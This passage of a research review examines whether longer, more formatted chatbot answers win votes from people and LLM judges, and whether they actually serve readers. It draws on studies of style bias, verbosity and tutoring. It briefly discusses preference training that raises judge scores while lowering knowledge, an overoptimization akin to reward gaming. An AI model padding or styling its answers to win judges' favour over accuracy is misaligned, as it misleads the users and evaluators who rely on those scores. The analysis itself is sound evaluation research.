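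*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to the experiment that arenas need, because it includes human choices. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asked people to choose between the original and the rewritten version for 100 pairs per feature. They used these choices to measure how often reward models disagreed with the human majority. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test can detect a strong preference but could easily miss one as small as the 56% win rate that LMSYS's length coefficient implies. The rewriting may also change the content, especially when it makes an answer longer.

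*The Decision to Verify* (2026) controls both content and style, but it studies how far people rely on a chatbot's answers, not which answers they vote for. For each question, the researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect answer in a neutral tone, then had a chatbot rewrite each in a warm tone. They also made small edits so that the correct and incorrect answers had a similar structure. An arena could ask people to vote between these four versions. If voters often chose the warm, incorrect answer over the neutral, correct one, that would be direct evidence that a warm tone can outweigh accuracy.

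## Are the longer, more formatted answers better for the reader?

Longer answers can help readers who want advice or an explanation, but on short factual questions the extra text adds little, and a wordy answer is more likely to be wrong. Much less is known about formatting, because few studies have measured how headers and bullets affect readers' understanding.

### Judges forgive errors more easily than brevity

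In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether a longer answer can win a comparison even when it is wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, with half of the answers about 100 words long and half about 50. Some answers were correct, some contained deliberate factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a person learning English. The researchers then checked and edited the answers by hand. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

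Crowd-workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in 5,280 pairings. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers call experts, judged 200 of the pairings. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1,000.

| Answer | Words | Crowd-workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
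| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |
| Several minor factual errors | 100 | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
| Several major factual errors | 100 | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical errors | 100 | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd-workers rated long answers with several major errors 55 Elo points above short, correct ones, which means the long answers would get about 58% of the votes, counting ties as half. GPT-4 penalized major errors heavily but still rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short, correct ones, equivalent to 65% of the votes. The experts rated the short, correct answers well above the long ones with major errors, but their ratings are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

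GPT-4's problem was partly how it weighed errors, since it sometimes preferred a flawed answer even after identifying the mistakes. When Wu and Aji asked it to judge accuracy alone, the short, correct answers scored 1,158 and the long ones with several minor errors scored 993. Asking crowd-workers the same question helped much less. They rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short, correct ones (955 against 963).

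Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a similar imbalance in a newer LLM judge. They altered one model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions in several ways and had GPT-4o mini judge each altered set. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%. Extreme compression can make an answer harder to follow, even if it keeps every claim, so some of the 63% may be fair, but a penalty for brevity nearly five times as large as the one for a major factual error is still hard to defend.

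The researchers also asked four LLM judges to give each answer an overall verdict and score its style, correctness, conciseness and two other qualities. Across models, the overall verdict had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. This is weaker evidence of bias than the results from the altered answers, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also give it high marks for everything else.

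### Preference training and tests with known answers

Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") to measure quality without relying on a judge's preferences. It has 152,380 test items with known answers and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test small Llama 3 models before and after DPO. The models were first trained on different sample answers, and DPO then used the same preference data for all of them. In the table, the judge score is the Arena-Hard score.

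| Sample answers | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge score rose in all three cases while world knowledge fell by one or two points, more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following are small enough to be noise. Safety improved, by five points in the Magpie model, so DPO did more than change the style.

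These results are close to what overoptimization predicts, but with only one measurement before DPO and one after, they can't show whether knowledge first rose and then fell. They also don't isolate the effect of length. Feuer and colleagues describe their best-scoring model's answers as "verbose, didactic, blandly polite", but the same training may have reduced its knowledge for reasons unrelated to length. In the same experiment, another preference-training method, ORPO, did better than DPO, so the loss of knowledge may depend on the method.

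The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of quality, but the paper's comparison of eight leading models doesn't establish this. Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the relationship could be strong or absent.

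### Wordy answers are more often wrong

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) studied verbosity compensation, in which a model told to be concise still writes an answer that it could have shortened without losing information. They chose questions with reference answers of at most three tokens, told 14 models to use a single phrase if possible, and counted any answer over three tokens as verbose. Most questions required finding a fact in a long text. One model wrote "It is very large" when the correct answer was that a dataset had 3,029 items. Other verbose answers repeated the question or listed several guesses.

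Every model gave some verbose answers. GPT-4o's answers were verbose 29% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on general-knowledge questions to 50% on questions about whole books and film scripts. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, at 14%. These rates don't carry over to ordinary chat, where a four-token answer isn't too long.

The researchers measured accuracy by recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contained. Recall averaged 12 points lower for verbose answers than for concise ones. The largest gap was for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, where concise answers scored 56% and verbose ones 28%. Since extra words can raise recall but never lower it, the measure if anything favoured the verbose answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash was one exception, as its verbose answers about books and scripts scored nine points higher. More capable models didn't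 reliably have a smaller gap, and GPT-4o's was above average at 15.5 points.

### Does length cause the errors?

The concise and verbose answers in this study responded to different questions, and hard questions could make a model both wordy and wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, however long its answers are. If 70% of its concise answers and 40% of its verbose ones are to easy questions, its accuracy is

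concise: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

verbose: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

The gap is 12 points, even though length has no effect on accuracy. The numbers are made up, but other results suggest that something like this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that models were more uncertain when their answers were verbose, on all five of their datasets. A model that doesn't know the answer may hedge or list several possibilities, and shortening its reply wouldn't make the answer correct.

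*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) tests this more directly on mathematics problems. Incorrect responses were generally much longer than correct ones. Training a model to prefer shorter responses cut their average length by 30–60%, mostly by shortening the incorrect ones, while accuracy fluctuated without falling much. If length had caused many of the errors, cutting it this much should have raised accuracy noticeably. The result also means much of the text wasn't needed to reach the right answer.

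In conversations, however, long replies may themselves do some harm. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated ten conversations for each combination of model and task, then grouped them by the average length of the model's replies. On five of six tasks, performance was 10–50% higher in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. Task difficulty can't explain this, because the comparison holds the task and the model fixed. Short replies often contained a single clarifying question, which kept the conversation on track. Some of the difference could still arise because models write longer replies after a conversation has gone wrong.

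### What the extra text contains

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* labelled the text of 500 answers that ten models gave to mostly factual questions, to find out what fills long answers. Its "minimal answer" is similar to YapBench's, except that it can be wrong.

| Type of text | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Minimal answer | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | 21% |
| Irrelevant text | 18% |
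| Reasoning and explanations | 11.5% |
| Politeness and offers of further help | 5% |
| Repetition | 2% |

About a third of the text was therefore information or explanation that some readers might want, and about a quarter was mostly waste. The share of waste is probably lower in commercial chat models. Much of the irrelevant text came from Microsoft's small Phi-3 models and from Llama 3 models, some of which wrote more than 1,000 tokens in reply to simple questions. Newer models, such as GPT-4o mini, added more information and explanation than older ones did, and that kind of growth is harder to dismiss as padding.

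The researchers then tried to shorten the answers. Adding "Answer briefly" to the prompt cut their length by about 38%, and asking for only the minimal answer cut it by about 60%. To check what was lost, they measured the answers' overlap with the reference answers. The shorter answers contained slightly less of the reference text, but a larger share of their own text matched it. A score combining both measures improved, but shortening answers nearly always raises that score when the reference answers are short. The slight drop in coverage of the reference text is a better estimate of the loss, and it suggests that most of the requested information survived.

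No readers judged whether the shorter answers were still useful. When asked how many metres are in 29 centimetres, Gemma 2 normally explained the conversion step by step, but its minimal answer was just "0.29". That is enough for somebody cutting a shelf, but a pupil learning to convert units would need the steps.

### Explanations for learners

The best evidence on learners comes from *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), which analysed conversations between an AI tutor and students on an undergraduate course. It examines whether the tutor's next reply helped in 1,718 cases where the previous one had confused a student. Those replies averaged 442 words.

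Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. In the quarter of cases with the shortest replies, 16.2% of students showed understanding, compared with 6.1% in the quarter with the longest. Encouraging or sympathetic language made no detectable difference. Replies with an example, analogy or comparison had about twice the odds of being followed by understanding (odds ratio 2.08), though only 90 replies had one.

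If these figures reflected cause and effect, a 100-word example would still raise the odds by 66% (2.08 × 0.80 ≈ 1.66). At about 330 words, an example's length would cancel its benefit. But the tutor may have written more when the student's difficulty was harder to resolve, which would make length look more harmful than it is. The study also counted moving to a new topic as a sign of understanding, and some students who did so may have given up.

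### Reasoning that readers can check

An answer that shows its reasoning gives readers a chance to catch mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. All the answers included a step-by-step analysis and were between 42 and 150 words long.

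| Answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Correct | 71% | 81% | 80% |

The figures are estimates of how often people judged the answer correctly. When the model was wrong, people seem to have done best with medium-length explanations, but the evidence is thin. The seven wrong answers were split among three length groups, so each group had only two or three questions, and the errors in the medium group may just have been easier to spot. The more reliable finding is that people often accepted a wrong conclusion even when the reasoning didn't support it.

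Written reasoning can also improve the answer. A model without a reasoning mode has to work through a problem in its visible answer, so forcing it to be brief may make it less accurate. A model with a reasoning mode can do most of this reasoning before it answers, then show readers only the steps they need.

### Length and formatting in real conversations

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) counted how often users repeated a request or said an answer had confused them in more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health, nearly all with ChatGPT. Neither length nor formatting had a fixed relationship with these signs of difficulty. Users repeated requests less often when short answers had a varied vocabulary, but this difference shrank as answers got longer.

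In the finance conversations, each extra formatting element per 30 words was associated with 10% higher odds of a repeated request, but formatting had no clear association with users saying they were confused. Users doing complex research had about twice the odds of repeating a request. Although the researchers adjusted for the user's goal, formatted answers may still have gone to people with harder problems. People also repeat requests for reasons other than confusion, such as to get a different version.

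The result does not support the idea that more bullets make an answer easier to use, but it is too weak to show that they make it harder. By contrast, the meta-analysis that Zilinskas and colleagues cite found that headings and emphasis improved learning on average, but it covers learning materials, where an editor can choose what to emphasize. Formatting probably helps when it reflects real structure, such as the order of steps in a procedure, and does little for a two-sentence answer split into bullets.

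### Which requests need more text

When a reader wants a single fact or command, extra text after the answer makes little difference, because the reader can stop. But in about 19% of the answers labelled for *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, the minimal answer wasn't at the beginning, so readers had to search for it. Extra text does more harm if it consists of several guesses, because the reader has to work out which one is right.

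General advice benefits from some detail. When Wu and Aji asked their experts about helpfulness alone, correct answers of 100 words had an Elo score of 1,208 and correct answers of 50 words had 979. That gap means the experts would find the longer answer more helpful about 79% of the time. This supports writing 100 words instead of 50, but it isn't evidence that a chat model should write 500.

People learning something need explanations and examples, but a confused student probably needs one good example more than a longer version of the previous explanation. When a request leaves out something important, a short clarifying question usually works better than a long answer based on a guess. The one exception in the simulated conversations was a task called Actions, where the shortest replies did worse.

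A longer answer is better when the user asks for detail, because it follows the instruction. The right length is harder to judge when the user hasn't said how much detail they want. A short answer with an offer to explain lets that user choose, though they have to send another message to get more. This works less well when the short answer leaves out a safety warning, because the user may not know to ask for it.
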